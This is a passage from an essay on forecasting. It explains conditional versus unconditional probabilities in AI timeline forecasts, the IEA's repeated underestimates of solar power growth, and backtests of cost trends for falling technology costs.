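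The group now gives most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, puts the present uplift at 2, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and places the milestone at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. A milestone of 32 would take only four months longer to reach. The calculation can be done without knowing what engineers will discover, but it assumes that the doubling time stays the same. The estimate of that doubling time comes partly from surveys in which AI company employees judge their own speed.

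### When the past average stops being a guide

Econometricians call a lasting change in a statistical pattern a structural break. Michael Clements and David Hendry, who studied why economic forecasts fail, concluded that shifts in the average or trend around which a quantity moves usually do more damage than other changes in a model's equations.

Suppose a quantity varies randomly around a fixed average, with variance σ². Someone who always forecasts the average has an expected squared error of σ². Someone who always forecasts the last value has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the last value is also noisy. Now the average jumps by an amount d. The first forecaster's expected squared error rises to σ² + d² and stays there until they notice the change. The second makes one bad forecast and then returns to 2σ². If the jump is three times σ, the expected squared errors after that one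 bad forecast are 10σ² for forecasting the old average and 2σ² for repeating the last value.

Lucas described forecasters doing something similar. When an equation had recently predicted too much, they lowered its constant term, and their forecasts were better than those from the published equations. But forecasters can make this adjustment only after the break has shown up in the data. CBO publishes new forecasts every year, so it could eventually correct for the slowdown in Medicaid spending. A single forecast for 2045 can't be corrected this way, even if its author is good at adjusting forecasts from year to year.

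Gradual drift causes trouble too. Lucas thought that technological change probably shifts the economy's production relations in random steps. Suppose the growth rate of some technology changes by a random amount of about 5 percentage points each year, and a forecaster extends today's rate. After h years, the typical error in the logarithm of the forecast is

0.05 × √(h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6)

That amounts to about 5% after one year, a factor of 2.7 after ten years and a factor of almost 15 after twenty. The forecaster could have an excellent record on one-year forecasts and still know very little about the level twenty years from now.

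The philosopher Toby Ord makes the point less formally in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. If AI transforms the world in 2028, it will probably do so with the same US president and the same leading companies as today. By 2035, the industry may have gone through a crash, export controls may have helped China build its own chip industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. Ord notes that nine years ago there were no large language models. A snapshot forecast for 2028 can therefore assume far less about politics and technology than one for 2035, even if their wording is the same.

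### From a conditional to an unconditional forecast

A forecaster can still hold policy fixed if readers have a way to put the missing possibilities back in. Let M be the event that AI reaches some milestone by 2035, and let S be the event that governments slow AI development before then. If M happens, it happens either with S or without it, so

P(M) = P(M and S) + P(M and not S)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Substituting this gives the law of total probability:

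P(M) = P(M | S) × P(S) + P(M | not S) × P(not S)

Suppose the milestone has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance. Then

P(M) = 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.045 + 0.42 = 0.465

The unconditional forecast is 46.5%. Someone who read the 60% as a forecast of what will happen would be 13.5 percentage points too high. In general, that gap is

P(S) × [P(M | not S) − P(M | S)]

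The gap is small if a slowdown is unlikely or would make little difference. With a 2% chance of a slowdown, the gap in this example is less than one point, and hardly anyone needs to care about the distinction.

The chance that the condition fails usually grows with the forecast horizon. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives an example in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If each month has a 3% chance of some huge upheaval, a scenario writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include one. But the chance of getting through a year without an upheaval is 0.97¹² ≈ 69%, and through five years only about 16%. Lifland thinks he and his co-authors probably included too few such events.

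People can also forecast the probability of the condition. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* collects older estimates from users of the forecasting site. They gave a 25% chance that the US and China would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2035 and, on a separate question, a 40% chance that the two countries would sign such a treaty. A treaty that only monitors AI might not slow its development. But if these figures were the chances of a slowdown, the unconditional forecast in the example would be about 49% or 42%. Moving from a conditional to an unconditional forecast adds uncertainty about the condition, which forecasters may have good reasons to keep separate.

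Governments might react to the forecast itself. Suppose the milestone has a 60% chance of being reached without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is always half the published probability. If a forecaster publishes 60%, a slowdown becomes 30% likely and the true probability falls to 46.5%. Publishing 46.5% instead makes a slowdown less likely, so the true probability rises to 49.5%. Repeating the correction leads to about 49%, the only forecast that stays correct once published. In other cases, there might be no such forecast. If governments slowed AI whenever the published figure was at least 50%, and never otherwise, the true probability would be 15% after any forecast of 50% or more and 60% after any lower one.

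### Why a conditional probability is not a causal claim

The 15% is the chance of the milestone in futures where a slowdown happens, for whatever reason, and that reason may also affect AI progress. The 60% and the 15% therefore don't show that a slowdown would reduce the chance of the milestone by 45 points.

The blog Astral Codex Ten uses an election to explain the problem. Forecasters in 2025 might have expected a weaker economy in 2027 if the Democrats won in 2026. But a bad economy in 2026 could help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027, so the forecast wouldn't show that voting for them harms the economy.

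In the AI example, a crisis that cut the supply of advanced chips might make a slowdown agreement easier to reach and also delay the milestone. The table divides 1,000 imagined futures according to the probabilities above. Each cell shows how many futures of that kind include the milestone.

| | Slowdown | No slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip crisis | 24 of 240 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| No chip crisis | 21 of 60 (35%) | 408 of 640 (64%) |
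| All futures | 45 of 300 (15%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |

A slowdown lowers the chance of the milestone by 10 percentage points when there is a crisis and by about 29 points when there isn't. Crises occur in 30% of the futures, so the average effect is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 29 ≈ 23 points, about half of the apparent 45. This assumes that the chip crisis is the only common cause. The bias can also go the other way if governments act only when AI is already close to the milestone, because slowdowns will then occur mostly in futures where progress is fast and will look less effective than they are.

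Forecasters can get closer to a causal claim by adding more conditions, as the table does. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI forecasting systems. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using a strategy game in which researchers can observe causal effects directly by returning to a saved position, changing one thing and playing on, which nobody can do with AI policy.

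### The conditions in actual AI forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain to guess how much compute that would take. Cotra said she had not tried to model outside events that might halt the normal progress of AI research. Her timelines therefore assume that no such event happens, although people often quote the dates without that condition.

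AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, included the condition in its question. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that human scientific activity continued without major negative disruption. A world war would clearly break that condition. A treaty that limited the training of large AI models but did not restrict other science might not, and respondents may have disagreed about whether to allow for one. The question was about whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it, so rules against using AI would not count against a forecast.

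The AI Futures Project published many forecast dates before it stated what they were conditional on. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder and superintelligence. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. According to the group's next update, its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice the forecasters had not thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed that there would be none. The forecasts are now "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible".

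This makes the earlier dates hard to score. If a government restricts AI in 2027 and the Automated Coder arrives in 2031, a forecast that allowed for slowdowns was too early, but one that assumed none remains untested. The new wording settles which kind of forecast the group means from now on, but it is still vague. Read literally, it also excludes a stock market crash, a shortage of electricity permits and a company's decision to delay a model for safety reasons. Some of these are likely over any five-year period, so the condition may never hold exactly. To correct for this, as CBO does for new laws, someone would have to estimate at the time how many months of delay each obstacle had caused.

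The group also uses its model to estimate how policies that reduce compute would affect progress, which is the use Lucas warned about. The data come from years when companies' compute grew every year, and researchers facing a limit might put much more effort into making do with less.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a different kind of condition, which is that the forecast event happens. The institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's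 was 2047.

These dates don't assume that governments leave AI alone. Panelists could allow for regulation, wars and recessions as they saw fit, as long as the milestone still arrived this century. But leaving out the futures in which it doesn't arrive makes the dates earlier. Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough unconditional version:

| By the end of | Experts, if it happens before 2100 | Experts, unconditional |
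|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises evenly between those years. These dates are approximate because the medians for the different questions may come from different people. The experts' 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2028 are dates for different milestones under different conditions, so only part of the gap between them reflects disagreement about how fast the technology will improve.

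A forecast can also make an assumption about technology while leaving policy open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Some forecasters accepted the assumption of rapid progress but expected smaller warning events to lead governments to adopt protective rules before a catastrophe occurred.

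### Whether a no-slowdown forecast leaves out too much

The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that Cotra's timelines may omit the decisive factor. He acknowledged that a forecast assuming no regulation isn't misleading if it states that condition clearly. But if regulation delays AI by 20 years, every such forecast will look bad in hindsight, however well its author understood the technology.

He had some reasons to take a long delay seriously. Governments tightly regulate nuclear power, human cloning and genetic engineering, although they let cars and computers spread with few restrictions. Advanced AI would make many decisions that people now make, so voters and officials might well resist it. Forecasts like Cotra's also assume that progress depends on huge amounts of compute. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to control, so the more a forecast relies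 on compute, the easier it should be for a government to make it wrong.

Others replied that people may not take AI seriously enough to regulate it until it is too late, and that rivalry between countries would make any limit hard to agree on. Barnett found the second argument plausible but too pessimistic about cooperation, since countries had lived with nuclear weapons without the world government that Bertrand Russell considered necessary. Neither side had much evidence about how likely a slowdown was. But even a moderate probability matters when the delay is long, because a 30% chance of a 20-year delay makes the expected date six years later.

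The AI Futures Project defends its condition by arguing that a forecast of the fastest feasible progress is more informative than one that weighs up possible slowdowns. This is a strong argument when the forecast is for a government deciding whether to slow AI down. In the earlier example, it would be strange to tell ministers that the risk is only 46.5% because they will probably do something about it. If that number reassured them and they did nothing, the right number would be 60%. Like a member of Congress voting on a tax cut, they need to know what happens if they don't act. They also need a causal estimate of the risk if they do act.

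The argument doesn't help people who have no say in the decision. A university planning its courses for 2035, or a pension fund choosing its investments, has to live with whatever governments do, so it needs the 46.5%. Even for ministers, the argument covers only what they control. A minister considering a licensing law can decide whether to pass it but not whether a war interrupts the supply of chips. A forecast for that minister should hold the law fixed and weight the war by its probability. "As fast as is technically feasible" assumes that neither slows progress.

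## Energy scenarios under current policies

Solar power is the closest existing test of how well a snapshot forecast predicts a fast-moving technology. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has published its *World Energy Outlook* almost every year since 1994, with projections up to 28 years ahead. Solar power was a tiny industry when the series began, and anyone can now compare the old projections with what companies built.

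### What the scenarios hold fixed

The Current Policies Scenario assumes that governments adopt no policies beyond those firmly in place on a cut-off date. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) gives the latest cut-off as August 2026. The Stated Policies Scenario also includes concrete proposals and official strategy documents, but not aspirational goals such as those of the Paris climate agreement. Both scenarios use the same paths for population and economic growth, and neither includes breakthroughs such as nuclear fusion.

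The scenarios also differ in what happens after a policy's end date. Current Policies leaves the rule unchanged, while Stated Policies assumes it keeps tightening at the same pace. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives the example of Japan's car standards, which aim to get new cars down to about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km by 2030. New cars stay at that level under Current Policies but improve to about 3 litres by 2050 under Stated Policies.

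The IEA calls the Current Policies Scenario a "snapshot" of existing policies, but it fits only half of the definition of a snapshot forecast, because the IEA doesn't assume that historical patterns continue. It assumes that weak grids, scarce finance and similar obstacles will slow new technologies down. Hannah Ritchie, in Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?*, gives the most striking result. Annual solar installations rose tenfold from 2015 to 2024, but in the 2025 edition they then stay at about 540 gigawatts (GW) a year until 2035. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

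That is "no change" in the level of annual installations, whereas no change in their growth rate would mean another tenfold rise, to 5,400 GW a year by 2033. Even Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, solar optimists who wrote about the IEA's record in pv magazine, expect no more than about 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s. Neither assumption is a neutral default, and the IEA warns against reading its scenario as "business as usual".

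None of the scenarios is meant as a forecast, and the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) adds that the agency has no long-term forecast.

### Solar power in the old editions

In the 2010 edition's scenario, companies install less than 10 GW of solar capacity a year, bringing the world total to about 85 GW in 2017. The actual total that year was 402 GW, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018).

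The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012* allows a comparison over a longer period. In its central scenario, New Policies (the forerunner of Stated Policies), solar capacity grew from 67 GW in 2011 to about 600 GW in 2035. The projections below are linear interpolations between the years for which the IEA published figures.

| Year | Projected in 2012 | Actual | Actual ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|
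| 2017 | about 200 GW | 402 GW | 2.0 |
| 2022 | about 310 GW | 1,185 GW | 3.8 |
| 2025 | about 500 TWh | almost 2,700 TWh | 5.4 |

The last row compares annual electricity generation in terawatt-hours (TWh), which avoids differences in how statisticians measure the capacity of solar panels. The 2025 outcome comes from IEA data reported in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Ηλιακή ενέργεια* (2026). The same data imply that companies installed about 600 GW of solar capacity in 2025 alone, as much as the 2012 edition projected for the whole world in 2035.

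The gap between projected and actual solar capacity widened with the forecast horizon because actual capacity grew by about 30% a year from 2011 to 2022. In the New Policies Scenario, annual installations stayed roughly constant, so capacity rose almost in a straight line. Koomey notes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest data but never seemed to adjust the trend that followed. In the 2011 edition, the IEA projected that solar power would generate 740 TWh in 2035, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). A year later it raised this by 14%, to 846 TWh, although the world's solar capacity had grown by about 75% during 2011.

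After a decade of such errors, the 2022 edition was still too low. A straight line through its Stated Policies figures for 2020 and 2030 gives about 1,490 GW in 2025. Adding only the installations of 2024 and 2025 to the capacity of 2022 gives more than 2,300 GW. Differences in measurement explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

### Nuclear power, coal and total demand

By contrast, the 2010 edition overestimated nuclear power. It projected 470 GW of capacity by the end of 2017, a third more than the 353 GW that DW counted. Some of the gap arose because Japan planned for less nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, a policy change that nobody could have known about in 2010.

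Nuclear power has also fallen short of every IEA scenario since 2010 that works backwards from a climate goal, as Roger Pielke Jr. points out in The Honest Broker's *Hits and Misses* (2025). That is weaker evidence of bad forecasting, because those scenarios describe what governments would need to do to meet the goal, and governments didn't do it. Coal is a better example because the projections didn't start from a goal. The editions of 2006 to 2008 showed a massive increase in coal power, and the IEA had cut the projection substantially by 2010.

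Some critics see political bias in IEA projections of too little solar power and too much coal and nuclear power. Claudia Kemfert, an energy economist, told DW that the IEA had left out some costs of fossil fuels and nuclear power, probably for political and economic reasons. But forecasters with no stake in the IEA have made similar mistakes. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared dozens of forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with actual use, which was lower than almost every forecaster had considered plausible. It also describes a 1962 report in which the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the cost of nuclear plants would fall. Such optimism led utilities to subsidise early orders. Costs did not fall as predicted, and new orders had vanished by the 1980s.

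The IEA's record is much better for totals. Paltsev found that its 1994 projection of world energy demand in 2010 was off by only 10%, despite China's boom and the 2008 recession. The 1994 edition's oil price projection was much less accurate. It had the price rising to $28 a barrel by 2005 and then staying there, while the actual price from 2005 to 2010 was mostly $40 to $65 in the same dollars. As with CBO's forecasts of pensions and interest payments, accuracy depends more on the quantity being forecast than on the forecaster. Total demand is easier to project than the growth of a single new technology because it changes slowly and because too much of one fuel can offset too little of another.

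### Stronger policies or cheaper panels

One explanation for the solar errors is that governments did more than the IEA had assumed. Governments did introduce some new policies. ACCR (2025), an Australian shareholder group, compared successive editions of the Current Policies Scenario and found that the 2025 edition has 11% less fossil energy up to 2040 than the 2015 edition. ACCR attributes this to the steady introduction of new laws, although the IEA also updated its technology data between the two editions.

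The 2012 edition contains a way to test how much policy can explain. Besides its central scenario, the IEA modelled a "450 Scenario" with strong climate policies, and all three scenarios include solar generation in 2035:

| Scenario (2012 edition) | Solar generation in 2035, TWh |
|---|---|
| Current Policies | 524 |
| New Policies | 846 |
| 450 (strong climate policies) | 1,371 |

The highest of these figures was for 2035, and the world generated almost twice that much solar power in 2025. Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions also reached a record in 2025, at more than 38 billion tonnes, so governments had clearly not adopted the 450 package. They may still have supported solar power more strongly than the IEA assumed in that package, while doing less about everything else. But if solar costs had changed as the IEA expected, even much stronger policies would probably have led to far less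 solar power than the world actually generated.

Costs did not behave as expected. In 2012 the IEA projected that solar generating costs would fall by 40% to 60% in most regions between 2011 and 2035, which would still leave solar power more expensive than the wholesale price of electricity everywhere. According to Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, the agency now puts the fall since 2010 at 90%. About 44% had already happened by early 2012. If costs were 100 in 2010, they were 56 in early 2012 and are about 10 now, so they have fallen by a further 80% or so in half the time. (The two figures come from different sources, so this is only approximate.)

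Other modellers made the same mistake as the IEA. In *A new perspective on decarbonising the global energy system*, Ives, Righetti and colleagues (2021) found that major energy and climate models repeatedly underestimated the fall in solar costs. Many modellers assumed, without good evidence, that costs could not fall below a certain level, or used data that were already out of date. Ives and colleagues argue that the cost trend was steady enough to predict. Testing that claim requires backtests on many technologies, including those that fell short of expectations.

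Costs fell largely because of policy, so attributing the error mostly to costs would understate policy's role.

### How subsidies and costs drove each other

The 2012 edition explains how this happened. European governments offered feed-in tariffs, which guaranteed the owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 10 to 20 years. Chinese manufacturers responded by building far more factories than the new demand required. By 2011 the world's factories could make two-thirds more solar cells than were installed that year. This excess capacity and cheaper silicon pushed panel prices down sharply. The tariffs did not fall as fast, so owners earned high returns at low risk and bought even more panels.

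About 30 GW of new solar capacity was installed in 2011, around 60% of it in Germany and Italy. A year earlier, the IEA had projected less than 10 GW a year. The projection missed so soon that new policies are unlikely to be the main cause. Governments were slow to cut feed-in tariffs as panels became much cheaper, which led to more solar installations than the IEA had expected.

The IEA understood this process but expected it to weaken, with costs falling more slowly once manufacturers corrected the oversupply. In 2026 more than 90% of major Chinese solar manufacturers reported losses amid severe overcapacity and price wars, according to Business Today's *India saved $100 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years*.

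This kind of feedback makes it very hard to adjust for policy changes as CBO does. Suppose a new subsidy directly raises solar installations by 10%. The extra production lowers costs, and lower costs lead people to install more panels, adding a fraction f of the first increase. That lowers costs again, and so on. The total increase is

10% × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = 10% / (1 − f)

If f is 0.2, the subsidy raises installations by 12.5%. If f is 0.8, it raises them by 50%.

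If the true value is 0.8 but the forecaster's model uses 0.2, someone who scores the forecast with that model will subtract 12.5 points for the subsidy and count the remaining 37.5 as an error. Someone who uses the true value will subtract all 50 points and find no error, even though the forecaster badly misjudged how costs respond to production. The two scorers disagree about whether to attribute the fall in costs to the policy or to the technology, when both caused it.

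CBO takes the first approach, which works because the effects of most tax and spending laws don't multiply in this way. Its mistaken estimate for student loans was a small part of a large budget, but for solar power, a mistake in estimating a policy's effects could be larger than everything else in the forecast.

The adjustment also has to include the effects of other countries' policies. German and Italian electricity customers paid for much of the early demand for solar panels, and the cheaper Chinese panels that followed were also available to buyers in India. A scorer who corrected a forecast for India only for the effects of India's own new policies would miss this.

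Costs also influence policy. Some governments cut their tariffs when panels became cheaper, while others became more ambitious because solar power had become affordable. After the war with Iran disrupted oil and gas supplies in 2026, many governments increased their support for renewables. In WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026), the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, attributed this mainly to energy security but noted that falling costs had already made renewables competitive in many markets. If solar power still cost what it did in 2010, the same crisis would probably have produced different policies. Subtracting those policies as an outside shock would therefore also remove some effects of the cost decline, which the IEA had failed to foresee.

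A forecaster can't solve this by assuming strong feedback for every technology. Nuclear power also had government support and early buyers, but more deployment didn't bring its cost down. Its average cost rose over the last 50 years, partly in response to public concerns about safety, as Ives and colleagues note.

AI development has feedback that can speed it up or slow it down. Better AI systems attract investment, which pays for the compute to develop the next ones. Chip manufacturers expand when they expect more demand, and a larger supply of chips makes further progress easier. Governments may subsidise data centres because AI looks valuable, or restrict AI because it looks dangerous. Suppose AI advances faster than forecast in 2027, and an alarmed government restricts chip sales in 2028. A scorer can't simply adjust for the months of delay, because the restriction wouldn't have happened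 if the forecast had been right.

### Whether a scenario can be wrong

Critics have pointed to the solar record for years. The IEA's spokesperson told DW that these critics misunderstood the purpose of the *Outlook*, which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions" based on actual government policies. On this view, any change of policy meant that the scenarios' condition no longer held.

This defence has merit, because if governments strengthen their support for solar power every year, a projection based on current policies should be too low every year, even if it is exactly right about what would happen under those policies. Repeated errors in the same direction would normally suggest a bad method, since a forecaster should learn from them. But the IEA could have removed this bias only by guessing future policy, and the result would no longer have been a Current Policies Scenario.

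But the defence only covers policy. The IEA's own judgments about technology and markets, not any country's laws, led it to project that solar costs would fall by no more than 60% by 2035 and that annual installations would stay flat. The feedback makes it impossible to say exactly how much of the error these judgments caused, but the 2011 miss and the 450 Scenario results both suggest that it was a lot. The current version contains similar judgments. If solar installations keep rising while laws stay as they are, the 2025 edition will have been wrong about the obstacles, and the IEA won't be able to attribute the error to policy changes.

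Critics also reply that people use the scenarios as forecasts whatever the IEA calls them. When the Current Policies Scenario returned in 2025, after a five-year absence, many newspapers reported that oil and gas demand would keep rising until 2050. Ritchie collected headlines from the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, among others. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, from the American energy think tank NCEA, welcomed the scenario as a "more realistic baseline". The US government also seems to have expected people to act on the scenarios, because it put pressure on the IEA over them. It provides 14% of the agency's budget, and its energy secretary, Chris Wright, had threatened to leave the agency unless it changed how it operates, as Solar Daily reported. The administration had objected to projections of falling demand for fossil fuels. The IEA says it brought the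 scenario back because the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed.

The IEA has stated its disclaimer many times and isn't responsible for every careless headline. But it also promotes the *Outlook*, in *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), as the "most authoritative source of global energy analysis and projections". An investor deciding whether to build a gas plant that will run until 2055 needs an unconditional forecast. If the IEA offers only conditional forecasts that far ahead, many investors will treat the most plausible-looking one as unconditional.

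Craig and colleagues think nobody can validate long-range energy models the way engineers validate satellite orbits, because the structure of the economy changes. They suggest judging such forecasts partly by whether they help people plan. The solar projections did badly by that standard too. A planner who relied on the 2012 edition would have prepared for about a fifth of the solar electricity that arrived by 2025. Hans-Josef Fell, a German advocate of renewables, told DW that the projections probably delayed serious attention to renewables by making them look expensive and slow. He didn't estimate the delay, and solar power still grew about 30% a year.

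The IEA also publishes a shorter-term outlook that it calls a forecast. In November 2026 it predicted almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, more than three-quarters of it solar. That is around 600 GW of solar a year, roughly the same as in 2025. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect annual solar installations to reach 1,000 GW by 2030. If they do, the IEA will find it much harder to argue that it never made a prediction, because its forecast already allows for some policy changes, including less favourable rules in China.

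## Backtests of technology trends

Ives and colleagues argued that solar costs had fallen steadily enough to be predictable. One steady trend is weak evidence that costs were predictable, because anyone looking back can find some technology that followed a steady trend. A backtest is harder to pass, because researchers choose a rule, apply it at each past date using only earlier data, and measure the errors for every technology with a usable record.

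### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(−rt)

If r is 0.10, the cost halves about every seven years. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for the cost of airplanes, replaces the calendar with cumulative production, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

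cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so with w = 0.32 the cost falls 20% per doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

The rules imply very different policies. Under Moore's law a government can wait for solar panels to get cheap, while under Wright's law someone has to buy them while they are still expensive. But it is hard to tell from past data which rule is right. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law makes costs fall at the constant rate r = w × g, as Moore's law predicts. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year and both rules fit perfectly. If cumulative production then starts doubling every 18 months, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 14% a year, but Moore's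 law still predicts 7%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules. One formula that combined time and production fitted the known data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

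*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two rules usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement shouldn't add confidence to a forecast.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a forecast from Moore's law is likely to be. They worked with the logarithm of cost, y, and assumed that it follows a random walk with drift:

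y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so if a silicon shortage makes panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

A forecaster doesn't know μ, so she averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average for τ years. Her error has two parts:

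error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

An average of m changes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m. Multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the first part contributes σ²τ²/m. The second part is a sum of τ independent shocks and contributes σ²τ. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the variances add:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Most of the error comes from new shocks up to a horizon of m years, and from misjudging the trend beyond that. The table uses σ = 0.15, the value for solar modules, and ten years of past data.

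| Horizon | τ + τ²/m | Typical error in the logarithm | Typical error factor | With correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.5 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 20 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 years | 60 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

An error factor of 3.2 means that about two-thirds of outcomes should fall between the forecast divided by 3.2 and the forecast multiplied by 3.2. For forecasts 20 years ahead, the factor falls from 3.2 with ten years of data to 2.3 with 33 years.

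The last column is closer to the published model. A good year tends to follow a good year, so shocks take longer to cancel out. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. Without this, the formula predicts only about half the squared error they observed. They chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the observed errors, which explains some of the good fit, but this single value fit the errors at all twenty horizons.

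"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) tested a forecasting model on past cost data for 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. They divided each forecast error by the error size the model predicted for that technology and horizon, and the scaled errors roughly followed the single distribution that the model implies. For solar modules, the method gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

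Technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the data and had the largest shocks (σ = 0.83). With ten years of such data, a five-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of almost 10, compared with 1.5 for solar modules. AI capabilities are also changing quickly, so the solar figures probably understate the error in forecasting them.

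These error ranges have a big advantage over a snapshot forecast because they include whatever effect wars, new subsidies and changes to safety rules had on costs during the years in the data. The trend is therefore closer to an unconditional forecast than a scenario with fixed policies is, if future shocks are about as large as past ones.

Forecasts from Wright's law lack this advantage. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the law with error ranges. In backtests on more than 50 technologies, with roughly 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors were close to the predicted size. But when Way and colleagues tested the method on solar, wind and batteries, they supplied the production figures for the later years, so the forecasts were conditional on production. Someone forecasting in 2010 would also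 have had to guess how many panels people would buy, which the IEA scenarios got so wrong.

Even so, simple trends did much better than the large energy models. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15%. If the cost was 100 in 2010, the average projection implies 77 in 2020, and the actual cost was about 20. Solar modules had become roughly 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and extending that trend gives 35. That is too high by a factor of about 1.8, a normal error for a ten-year forecast, according to the table.

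### Failed technologies and thin records

Technologies that fail rarely leave decades of cost data. Nagy and colleagues included any technology for which they could find at least ten years of cost data without gaps. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive.

They applied this filter to each full series, including the years that they then "forecast", which nobody in 1970 could have done. Way and colleagues note that the vast majority of technologies don't get steadily cheaper. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide, for example, has been in commercial use for 50 years without any fall in cost. The backtests therefore show how far improving technologies stray from their trends, but give much less evidence about whether a promising young technology will become one of them.

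The evidence is also thin at long horizons, despite the total of 6,391 forecasts. A 20-year forecast from five yearly changes needs 26 years of data, and only nine of the 53 series are that long, according to the lengths Farmer and Lafond list. Those nine allow 121 forecasts at exactly 20 years, many of them overlapping, and 54 of those forecasts are for the price of milk in the United States. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight doesn't change their overall results much. But 39 of the 53 series are for chemicals and metals, and it isn't obvious that price histories of materials such as polystyrene are very relevant to AI.

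Although the sample favors successful technologies, costs at longer horizons fell slightly more slowly than the trend predicted. The evidence for this bias comes only from horizons beyond 11 years, where few technologies remain in the sample.

The three studies are not independent confirmations either. Farmer is an author of all of them, and they draw on much the same data.

### Trends against experts

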